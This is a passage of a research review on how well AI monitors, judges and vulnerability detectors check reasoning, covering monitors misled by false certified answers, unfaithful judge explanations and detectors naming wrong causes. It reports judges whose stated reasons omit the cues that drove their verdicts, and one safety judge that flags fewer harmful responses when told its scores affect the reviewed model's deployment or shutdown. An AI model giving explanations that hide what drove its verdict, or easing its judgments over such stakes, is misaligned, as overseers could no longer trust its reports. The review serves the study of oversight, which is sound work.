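The programming dataset includes a harder test, in which other models had to say what was wrong with GPT-4's arguments that a program was correct or had a bug. Human annotators had found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion, though this is not a natural rate, since the prompts often specified which conclusion GPT-4 should defend. The best of the newer models named the problem 77% of the time when an argument reached the wrong conclusion, but the best score was only 40% when an argument reached the right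 conclusion for bad reasons. Human programmers scored 60% and 26% on the same two kinds of argument.

Those low scores may partly reflect some of the flaws being disputable, because when an argument reached the right conclusion, usually only one of the two annotators had noticed anything wrong with it. Still, both people and models found it much easier to criticise an argument when a wrong conclusion showed that it was flawed.

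### Physics solutions with and without the answer

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined mistakes that models made on their own. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems, in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had the right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but contained a false step.

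Eight models served as monitors, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. Each had to say whether a solution contained an error and give the number of the first false step. They worked under four main conditions:

- No answer: the monitor saw only the problem and the solution.
- Unverified answer: it also saw the reference answer, with a warning that this might be wrong.
- Certified answer: it saw the reference answer and learned that it was known to be correct. The instructions added that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.
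- Late answer: it gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the certified answer and could revise.

A rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the certified one catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions (77.6%) and passes all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 88.8% without using any of the reasoning. It misses all 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step, and it can never locate an error.

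Without the answer, no monitor matched the rule. Fable 5 came closest, at 84.4%. Even with the certified answer, the eight monitors averaged 79.6%.

That 79.6% was still well above the monitors' average of 63.7% without the answer, and a developer could easily mistake the gain for better reviewing. About a third of it came from fewer false alarms on sound solutions. The rest came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer, the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). The certified answer therefore gave monitors no detectable help in finding errors when the final answer was right.

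Providing the certified answer also made weak monitors look strong. Without it, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 52.8%. With it, Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of the wrong-answer solutions, almost as many as Fable 5 (99%).

The late-answer condition showed the same pattern. Once monitors saw the certified answer, they flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18% of the previously passed solutions that reached the right answer despite errors.

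### Where the flags landed

In the physics study, the monitor named the exact first false step in 26.1% of flawed solutions when it didn't have the answer and in 37.9% when it did. Yeadon and colleagues also pooled all the monitors' responses to the flawed solutions and sorted them by the location of the flag.

| Response to a flawed solution | No answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the error | 38.3% | 16.5% |
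| Flagged an earlier step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Flagged the exact step | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Flagged a later step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Right flags that named the exact step | 42% | 45% |

The last row shows exact flags as a share of all flags. The share of right flags that named the right step was about 42% without the answer (26.1 of 61.7) and 45% with it (37.8 of 83.5), so most of the gain in localisation came from flagging more solutions. In both conditions, an engineer who went to the step the monitor named would have found the first error less than half the time.

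These flags still identified the right step much more often than picking a step at random, which would have been right about one time in eight. The extra flags also fell on errors that monitors had missed before, which were presumably harder to find, so keeping the rate at 45% may be a modest achievement.

The largest increase was in flags that came too late. Yeadon and colleagues say this would fit monitors that start from the wrong conclusion and work backwards until something looks suspicious, though their experiment can't confirm it.

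Other researchers have begun to score both the flag and the reason for it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) does so in a test where judges work from a deliberately incomplete record, because judges can easily raise a flag for the wrong reason there.

### False certificates

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from solutions with right answers in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. To control for this, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only the answer they certified as correct. They ran this test on seven of the eight monitors.

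In one experiment, monitors reviewed 82 solutions with wrong answers and were told that each solution's answer was the known correct one. They flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no reference answer.

In 177 cases, a monitor working without the answer had identified the exact first false step. Monitors passed 98 (55%) of these solutions when given the false answer, but only 2 when given the true one.

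The other experiment used 50 sound solutions. The researchers certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and flagging rose by 58 points. This produced 199 new flags on solutions that the same monitors had passed when given the true answer. In 165 of them (82.9%), the monitor identified the error in a step of the reasoning instead of in the conclusion.

The steps had not changed, so the certificate must have caused the new flags, yet most of the explanations criticised the physics. This was partly due to the instructions, which were to give the number of the first false step. If the certified answer had been right, one of the steps would have had to be wrong, so a monitor that accepted the certificate and couldn't find the error had to guess. But someone who read only the explanation would see a specific objection to, say, step 4, with no sign that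 the certified answer had prompted it.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, no answer | Flawed solutions: change in flagging, false answer vs no answer | Sound solutions: change in flagging, false answer vs true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 84.4% | −64 points | +66 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.5% | −57 | +63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 63.2% | −27 | +72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.5% | −59 | +66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.0% | −24 | +72 |
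| Qwen3-32B | 52.8% | −23 | +46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.5% | −18 | +21 |

The best reviewers were not the hardest to mislead. Their detection rates had more room to fall, and DeepSeek V4 Flash changed little mainly because it flagged almost everything. But Fable 5 flagged only 19% of the flawed solutions when the certificate endorsed their answers, which is less than any monitor in the study flagged when given no answer.

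This is some of the most direct evidence so far on whether correct explanations make a monitor more robust, and it is discouraging. In more than half of the 177 cases, monitors reversed their verdict despite having diagnosed the error correctly. The correct diagnosis may still have helped a little. To tell, we would need to know how often monitors dropped flags that had named the wrong step, which Yeadon and colleagues did not report.

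*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges that check the values AI agents pass to their tools. The researchers added excerpts from the agent's history that contained the value under review, so the excerpts agreed with it whether it was right or wrong. Three of the four judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, while the fourth, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only 2.

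Benchmarks can also contain false certificates that no experimenter put there. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer to be incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them. They corrected these answers before testing the monitors. If a benchmark kept such an answer, a monitor would get credit for approving any solution that reached it.

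### When trusting the answer is reasonable

A monitor can reasonably rely on a certified answer. In the physics set, 45% of all solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with the right answer did (24 of 154). Learning that the answer is right is therefore a good reason to be less suspicious, and can even justify dropping a tentative diagnosis. It is a poor reason to drop a diagnosis the monitor is sure of, because the task was to find the first false statement, and a solution can contain one and still reach the right answer.

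It is also unclear how much the 24 errors mattered. In eight solutions, the model made the false claim while exploring an approach or later corrected it. Seven errors were in claims that the question did not ask about, and seven were slips in calculation that left the result unchanged. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One was about whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but it argued that an amplitude would go down, which is a different quantity.

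A supervisor might not want a monitor to flag a slip that the solver had already corrected, so low scores on these 24 solutions could exaggerate the problem. This objection applies less to the experiment that certified wrong answers, because a solution with a wrong answer must contain an error that matters.

Even experts had trouble agreeing on where the errors were. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 separately debated all of them. When the physicists' annotations and the AI debate both identified a first false step, the steps matched only 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Some of the flags counted as early or late may have landed on a defensible step.

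On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the debate and the final label all agreed, exact localisation rose from 38% without the answer to 63% with it, a bigger gain than on the full set. Knowing the answer may therefore help a monitor locate a clear error as well as suspect that one exists, although 19 cases are too few to estimate how much.

None of the errors was meant to deceive, so the study doesn't show how these monitors would handle reasoning that a model wrote to get past them.

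### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid disputes about where an error is by inserting it themselves. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps, for instance by changing a number or reversing an operation. Three judges read the full solutions and named the first bad step.

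| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Exact step named | Right flags that named it | Unaltered solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 72% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 65% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 63% | 49.3% |

The judges located errors more reliably than the physics monitors did, as one would expect with easier problems and one known error in each. But the false positives in the last column make their detection rates much less impressive. GPT-4.1 objected to more than half of the error-free solutions, so many of its flags on the altered solutions may have been unrelated to the planted step.

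False alarms could also explain why the misplaced flags were, on average, too early for all three judges. Each judge could name only one step, so if it objected to a sound step near the start, it could not report the real error later on. Mittal and Arike likewise suggest that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. Still, 76% to 81% of flags were within two steps of the error, which may be close enough for a human reviewer with time to read the surrounding steps.

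Mittal and Arike also ran an easier test, in which a judge saw a single step and everything before it and decided whether the step followed. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most planted errors, 94.7%, but it also rejected 29.6% of the sound steps, nearly three times as many as the others. It came last at locating errors in full solutions, so choosing a judge by its detection rate on single steps would have meant choosing the worst one for that task.

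### How often right answers come with invalid reasoning

The harm from checking only answers depends on how often a right answer comes with a bad argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a program that can check every step. The problems came from iGSM, which generates artificial word problems about nested quantities, such as manatees per marsh and organs per manatee. iGSM specifies which quantities each step should use.

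In one problem, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands will still get the right total, but the step is invalid. Ordinary readers could easily miss this because the arithmetic is correct.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid solutions. They then tested one of the models on longer problems.

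| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Right answers with invalid reasoning | Of these, errors visible only by comparison with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (hardest in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51% |

If a monitor approved every solution with the right answer, one in 200 of its approvals on problems of familiar length would rest on invalid reasoning, as would nearly one in three on the longest problems. In a test on only the familiar lengths, checking answers would look like a fine substitute for checking arguments. The monitor would apply the same rule throughout, but the distribution of solutions it reviews would shift, because the solver is more often right for the wrong reasons as the problems get harder.

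About half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations had correct arithmetic and used no undefined quantities. A reviewer who checked the calculations without going back to the problem would pass them too.

Written reasoning can even be irrelevant to the answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on problems paired with solutions to different problems. These models still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, mostly the short ones, although none of the solutions they wrote was valid. A model trained to give only the answer did slightly better, at 88%.

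The exact rates are weak evidence about today's leading models. These solvers had 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and were trained only on artificial problems. The checker is also strict, since it rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even when the two quantities are equal. But the models learned only from valid examples and had no incentive to hide anything, so neither bad training data nor deception can explain the invalid reasoning.

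### People who agree with the verdict

People also let the verdict colour their reading. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers in the United States an AI model's reasoning about a moral situation. Each person saw one picture, a short description, the reasoning and a verdict that the behaviour was or was not acceptable. The researchers varied three things:

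- The reasoning was sound, left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.
- The verdict matched or contradicted the label in MORALISE, a benchmark of moral judgments.
- The tone was hedged, neutral or confident.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system with similar judgments. Trust correlated more strongly with agreement (0.82) than with noticing an error (−0.45).

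| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict matches | Reported an error, verdict contradicts | Trust, verdict matches | Trust, verdict contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Step left out | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People trusted a system more when it invented details but its verdict matched the label (3.02) than when it reasoned soundly but its verdict contradicted the label (1.97). They also reported errors in sound reasoning nearly seven times as often when the verdict contradicted the label.

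A contrary verdict made people more likely to report errors in sound and flawed reasoning alike, but not much better at telling the two apart. With a matching verdict, they reported errors in contradictory reasoning 51 percentage points more often than in sound reasoning, and with a contrary verdict, 55 points more often. For reasoning with omissions, the gap was 27 points with a matching verdict and 21 with a contrary one. Certified answers similarly did little to help the physics monitors tell sound solutions from flawed ones. On solutions with the right answer, the monitors passed more of both, and their balanced accuracy rose only from 58.6% to 59.7%.

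Some of this is sensible, because the trust question asked about similar judgments in future, and a verdict that seemed wrong was a fair reason for a low rating. Some participants may also have counted a conclusion they rejected as an error in the reasoning. And moral verdicts have no answer key, so "contrary" means only that a verdict differs from the benchmark's label, which reflects what its annotators thought.

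Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who missed the problem trusted the system more. Their average trust rating was 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who noticed the problem gave 1.99. This comparison can't establish which came first, because people who already trusted the system may have read less carefully. Tone provides better evidence of cause because Park and colleagues assigned it at random. People reported errors in 47.0% of cases with a neutral tone and 40.5% with a confident one, but their trust stayed the same.

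Omissions were the hardest flaw to spot, and people noticed only 39% of them. Six AI models given the same task found 30% to 68% of the omissions, but 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Similarly, when Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from their mathematics solutions, their judges still rated the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. A reference score that accounted for the missing steps averaged 2.2.

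Asking a model directly about omissions helps it find them but also causes more false alarms. In Park and colleagues' tests, a prompt that targeted missing steps raised a model's detection of omissions to 90%, but the model also flagged half of the sound reasoning. A prompt that described all three types of error resulted in 79% detection of omissions with 20% false alarms.

Another approach is to show reviewers an argument for the other verdict too. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple oversight methods on people who knew that a model was usually right but sometimes wrong. The methods had no overall advantage, but in one of the two studies, people who saw arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers also reanalysed data from earlier work with more optimistic results and found that its human judges had probably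 benefited from knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

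## Vulnerability detectors that flag the right code and name the wrong flaw

Many real security flaws in software, called vulnerabilities, have a documented cause. When developers patch one in open-source software, they usually leave a public record consisting of an entry in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities and the code before and after the patch. Researchers can show a language model the old code, ask whether it is vulnerable and why, and compare the answer with what the developers changed.

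*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged as vulnerable. The function used strncpy, a standard command for copying text, in a way that could read past the end of the data. Claude blamed another command, sprintf, and called the use of strncpy "good practice". A developer who trusted this report would probably rewrite the sprintf line and leave the flaw in place.

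Patched code is also a hard test, since it may differ from the vulnerable version by a single line. A detector that relies on a general resemblance to risky code will flag both versions.

Early results on such pairs were poor, according to the review in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025). *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to compare models' reasons with ones written by people. In its test, GPT-4 judged both versions correctly in only about two of 15 real cases. *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek and colleagues, 2024) tested models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo, and all had a balanced accuracy between 50% and 55%.

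### How often the named cause is wrong

Lu and colleagues needed a reliable account of each flaw to compare explanations with, but the catalogue entries were too brief. They had GPT-5 write a short account of each flaw's cause from its entry, the patch, the developers' messages and discussions, and any screenshots from bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the evidence conflicted. They also worked out the causes of 100 other cases without seeing GPT-5's accounts, and their answers matched GPT-5's every time. The full dataset covers 4,998 vulnerabilities of 149 types.

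The main experiment used those 100 cases and 14 that the researchers had resolved by hand, each in a vulnerable and a patched version. Ten models reviewed all 228 samples twice, once without a hint and once with the type of flaw specified. GPT-5 then compared each explanation with the reference. It rejected explanations that blamed a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable or check, or were too generic. Experts also assessed a sample of 400 and found that 9% of GPT-5's rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances were mistaken.

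GPT-5 rejected the explanations for 725 (30.3%) of the 2,394 right verdicts. The rejection rate was 34.6% without the hint and 26.1% with it.

The total behind this figure includes correct passes of patched code, so it is not exactly the share of right flags that named the wrong flaw. Without the hint, the models gave 1,172 right verdicts but reviewed vulnerable code only 1,140 times, so some of those verdicts must have been passes. For some models, the rate for flags alone was much higher. Without the hint, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but named the right cause in fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its right flags came with the wrong cause.

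The verdicts were weak as well. Only 52.5% of all 4,560 were right, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 50%.

### How grading the reasons changes the score

Li and colleagues tested 13 models and changed the scoring so that a model's explanation could affect whether its verdict counted as correct. The table uses the more lenient of their two sets of rules.

| Code | Detector's response | Scored on the verdict | Scored on the reason too |
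|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Flags it for the right cause | Hit | Hit |
| Vulnerable | Flags it for a wrong cause | Hit | Miss |
| Patched | Flags the flaw that the patch removed | False alarm | False alarm |
| Patched | Flags something else | False alarm | Correct pass |

Grading reasons can lower the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same time. For example, if a detector flags every function and always blames something irrelevant, both rates are 100% when its verdicts are graded and 0% when its reasons are. Its accuracy on equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions is 50% either way, even though an engineer would get a useless report on every function.

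There is a good argument for the last row of the table, since a patched function may have some other weakness, or may look unsafe to a model that cannot see the code it depends on. Under the stricter rules, the model must ignore the unrelated finding and check again, up to four times. Both sets of rules accept an explanation that lists several possible flaws if the documented one is among them, which could reward a model for listing as many flaws as possible.

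Li and colleagues also gave the models much more of the surrounding code than earlier studies had. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy, and Li and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had underestimated LLMs. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the older results, because the context and the scoring both changed. They also found that in most false alarms, the model identified the patch but wrongly described it as incomplete.

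Lu and colleagues also count it as a miss when a model correctly flags vulnerable code but names the wrong cause, and they call the resulting F1 score reasoning F1. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had ordinary F1 scores of around 60–65%, but their reasoning F1 scores ranged from about 29% to 50%.

### What goes wrong in the explanations

From the flawed explanations in their sample of 400, Lu and colleagues identified 12 types of error in four groups:

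- Looking at the wrong part of the code (one type).
- Misreading the code (four types), such as losing track of where data goes or misjudging which branch will run.
- Faulty logic (four types), such as ignoring a safety check that refutes the conclusion, or mistaking a feature that often accompanies a flaw for its cause.
- Unsupported or empty text (three types), namely invented details, far-fetched attacks and boilerplate.

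GPT-5 then classified all 2,846 rejected explanations, including those behind wrong verdicts. Misreading and faulty logic were the most common types of error for every model. Hallucination was less common, and stronger models often did less of it, although the paper's abstract describes the bad reasoning as "hallucinated or causally wrong". A checker that only confirmed that the variables and functions in an explanation exist would therefore miss most of the errors.

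The errors also tended to occur together. For example, a model might misread a branch and then base a claim about the cause on that misreading.

### Results for newer models

*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 pairs of vulnerable and patched Python functions. Each model worked either from the function alone or with help from a smaller model that searched the rest of the project. When a model correctly flagged a function as vulnerable, GPT-4.1 compared its explanation with the documented flaw. Two security researchers each agreed with GPT-4.1's judgments on at least 94% of a sample of 50.

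The fifth column of the table, calculated from the others, shows how often the model flagged a vulnerable function when it did not identify the flaw.

| Model and access | Vulnerable functions flagged | Right cause named | Right flags with a wrong cause | Flagged without finding the flaw | Patched functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, function | 42 of 100 | 31 | 26% | 16% | 25% |
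| GPT-5.2, project | 53 | 36 | 32% | 27% | 28% |
| GLM-4.7, function | 54 | 29 | 46% | 35% | 43% |
| GLM-4.7, project | 59 | 32 | 46% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, function | 39 | 23 | 41% | 21% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, project | 80 | 36 | 55% | 69% | 45% |

Sun and Meng call a right flag with a wrong cause a "Lucky Hit". In five of the six rows, the last two columns show that models flagged vulnerable functions they had not understood about as often as patched functions, or less often. Most of the lucky hits therefore look like ordinary false alarms that happened to fall on vulnerable code. DeepSeek-V3.2 with project access flagged the vulnerable functions more often, so something in them may have prompted the flag even when the model named the wrong cause.

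Searching the project helped every model name more causes correctly, but it did not make a correct flag more likely to come with the correct cause. The wrong explanations were often "insufficient input validation", whatever the actual flaw was. Some correct flags whose explanations were marked wrong may still have identified real flaws, because Sun and Meng counted a plausible but undocumented flaw as wrong.

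Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) tested even newer models in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*. Two security experts read explanations for 64 pairs of functions with use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory after releasing it. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict 59–60% of the time but named the right type of flaw in only 13–16% of the vulnerable functions. According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the paper's table does not support this. Its closest figure is 61%, the error rate of Sonnet 5's claims about outside facts, such as known CVEs.

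In a larger experiment, six models filled in a structured record of what happened to each piece of memory along each path through the code. A program then checked the record against the code. Errors were about as common behind right verdicts as behind wrong ones:

| Error in the record | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables or operations missing or invented | 51% | 48% |
| Steps left out of the trace | 31% | 31% |
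| Wrong change in the state of memory | 39% | 39% |
| Conclusion inconsistent with the record | 64% | 59% |

These checks would have been little help in deciding which verdicts to trust. But a record can fail because it omits a variable unrelated to the flaw, so a failed check doesn't always mean the detector named the wrong cause. The verdicts may also have been too close to chance for a clear difference to appear. By the guessing formula, two-thirds of the right verdicts from a detector with 60% accuracy are lucky guesses.

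An LLM judge can repeat the mistake of the detector it reviews. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a detector relied on an outdated comment in the code and identified a harmless line as the flaw, and the LLM judge reviewing its explanation relied on the same comment.

Most of these tests gave the model a function or a selection of code. Agents that explore a project on their own may do better. In an exploratory test by Lu and colleagues, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex reached reasoning F1 scores of 78% and 81%, respectively, without a hint.

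### Rewriting code without changing what it does

A program behaves the same if someone renames its variables or adds lines that never run. Such changes can expose a detector that uses familiar names or layout as a shortcut.

Lu and colleagues tried this on 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of small artificial programs with known flaws. They removed giveaways, such as comments marking the flaw, and then applied 26 kinds of rewriting without changing the lines that caused the flaw. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two researchers checked that its meaning had not changed.

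Without a hint about the type of flaw, reasoning F1 fell by an average of 26.7 percentage points.

| Model | Reasoning F1, original | Reasoning F1, rewritten | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89% | 72% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 58% | 77% |
| Grok-4 | 69% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 23% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | 12% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 12% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 19% | 47% |
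| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 24% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 9% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 71% |

The two models with the best reasoning kept most of their score, but the next two lost two-thirds of theirs. The worst model kept nearly as large a share of its score as DeepSeek-R1 did. With the hint, models lost 14.5 points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 96% to 80%.

These figures do not show whether models with better reasoning kept their verdicts more often. Reasoning F1 falls both when a model changes its verdict and when it keeps the verdict but names a different cause, and Lu and colleagues do not report the verdicts separately for the rewritten programs.

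Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five small open models either to give only a verdict or to write an explanation as well. GPT-5.4 wrote the example explanations after seeing the right answers. When the researchers rewrote the test code, verdict F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the verdict-only models, but mostly by about one point or less for the models that wrote explanations.

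This offers some support for the idea that reasoning makes verdicts more stable, but Huang and colleagues did not compare correct explanations with incorrect ones. The models that reasoned also scored lower when the clean functions in the test were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, with F1 scores of 55–71% against 78–84% for the verdict-only models. Each verdict-only model would still have been ahead after losing seven points.

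Changing the clean examples did much more damage than rewriting. Huang and colleagues took the models that had learned to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated clean ones and tested them on vulnerable functions and their patched versions. The verdict-only models flagged about 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94–95% of the patched ones. The models that wrote explanations flagged 46–69% of the vulnerable functions and 40–65% of the patched ones. They raised fewer false alarms mainly because they flagged less of everything. The two rates differed by 2 to 3 points for the verdict-only models and 3 to 6 points for the others, so neither group could reliably tell patched functions from vulnerable ones.

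Memorization may have contributed to this result. The verdict-only models caught 97% of the vulnerable functions in the second test but only 80–85% in the original test, although both datasets drew on the same set of vulnerable functions. The increase suggests that some functions in the second test had been in the training data.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, found little correlation between detectors' accuracy on unaltered code and their robustness to superficial attacks.

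### Making the model show how its steps depend on each other

Lu and colleagues' remedy, DAGVUL, makes a model write its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps linked by arrows that never loop back. The graph has three kinds of step:

- Facts copied from the code, such as the size of a block of memory.
- Inferences, each of which must cite the earlier steps it depends on and name the kind of analysis it uses.
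- Conclusions, which either confirm a flaw and describe how an attacker could reach it, or explain which safeguard makes the code safe.

A model must establish everything a reasoning step depends on before taking that step. For example, before claiming that data will overflow a block of memory, it must state the block's size and trace the data to it.

The researchers first trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 8,157 example graphs, then used reinforcement learning with a two-part reward. A fixed rule checked that every chain of reasoning starting from a fact ended in a conclusion, though it could not verify that the individual steps were true. DeepSeek-R1 judged whether the conclusion matched the reference. This resembles the schemes that reward judges for their reasons as well as their verdicts, but it also checks the form of the argument.

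DAGVUL raised reasoning F1 by an average of 13.3 percentage points over eight alternatives, two of which were partial versions of DAGVUL itself, across two models and two prompts. The gain over the best alternative in each setting was 4 to 10 points.

The test set had 57 vulnerable and 57 patched samples, so the percentages for Qwen3-8B without a hint convert into counts.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Flaws found with the right cause | False alarms |
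|---|---|---|
| No extra training, asked directly | 31 of 57 | 27 |
| Trained on ordinary written reasoning | 49 | 46 |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary written reasoning | 36 | 31 |
| Trained on graphs, no reinforcement learning | 32 | 12 |
| DAGVUL without the reward for complete chains | 33 | 12 |
| DAGVUL | 33 | 3 |

DAGVUL found only two more flaws than the untrained model but raised far fewer false alarms. The model trained on ordinary reasoning found many more flaws, but it also flagged most of the patched code. Having to explain why code is safe may help a model recognise a repair, which the detectors in Huang and colleagues' study failed to do. DAGVUL might suit an engineer with little time to check false alarms better than one who must not miss a flaw.

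Lu and colleagues did not test DAGVUL on rewritten code, so it is unknown whether its better explanations make its verdicts more robust.

Another approach is to tell the detector what safe code should do. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn past patches into written rules. A patch for the messaging library libgadu led to the rule that a program making an encrypted connection must check that the security certificate belongs to the intended server. With that rule, the detector found the same check missing in another program, e2guardian.

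Here a correct reason did carry over to new code, but this is only one example, and the researchers chose it. On the PrimeVul benchmark, where both the verdict and the reason had to be right, the method found 37.7% of the flaws, about one and a half times as many as the best alternative.

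## Judges whose stated reasons did not drive their verdicts

The studies so far mostly checked explanations against the facts, such as a planted error or a documented flaw. That tests whether an explanation is correct, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reason for the verdict. When a false certificate led physics reviewers to blame a sound step, their explanations were specific but left out the certificate.

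Researchers can't look up the cause of a verdict, so they change one cue that should not matter, keep the rest of the case fixed, and check whether the verdict changes. If it does and the judge's explanation doesn't mention the cue, the explanation has left out something that affected the verdict.

### A worked example

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o with 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They gave the answers in each pair invented dates, 2025 for one and 1950 for the other, then swapped the dates and had GPT-4o judge the same answers again.

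| Dates shown to GPT-4o | Chose the first answer | Chose the second answer | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer 2025, second 1950 | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| First answer 1950, second 2025 | 42 | 58 | 0 |

If the dates had no effect, the two rows would match. The difference between 72 and 42 means GPT-4o changed its verdict on at least 30 pairs. The number could be as high as 86, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, so on the pairs where the verdict changed, GPT-4o argued first for one answer and then for the other, although neither answer had changed.

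A date can be relevant, since a scientific answer from 1950 may be outdated. But if a judge bases its verdict partly on the date, a faithful explanation would include it.

In a larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), two judges often mentioned the date when explaining their verdicts on factual questions. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma 3 27B's explanations and 57% of Qwen3 235B's, yet swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points. On creative writing, the shifts were almost as large (31 and 29 points), but the date appeared in none of Gemma's explanations and only 5% of Qwen's. A judge that discloses a cue in one kind of task may therefore fail to disclose it in another where the cue also affects its choices.

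Safety judges can respond to cues too. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to the judge's instructions about what its scores would mean for the model under review, such as retraining or permanent shutdown. As the judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses without this sentence. The judge flagged 23.3% when the sentence said high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning traces found no mention of the consequences.

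That was the largest shift in the study, and some of it could be noise because the researchers ran this judge with random sampling. They report that 58 of 72 comparisons showed leniency, but this count includes comparisons with no change.

### Labels on summaries of equal quality

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether labels naming a summary's source sway the judge. This is hard to test with accurate labels, because LLMs write better summaries than older programs that extract key sentences. The five judges preferred the LLM's summary to each older program's in at least 970 of 1,000 comparisons, but that preference could reflect quality alone.

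For most of their experiments, the researchers therefore had the same LLM write both summaries, as two paraphrases with the same content. Two people who compared 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. A strong preference on such pairs is unlikely to come from quality. The judges saw them under five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: a label attributed summary 1 to an LLM and summary 2 to an older program. On these pairs the second label was false, since an LLM wrote both.
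- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: credible-looking badges with no useful information.
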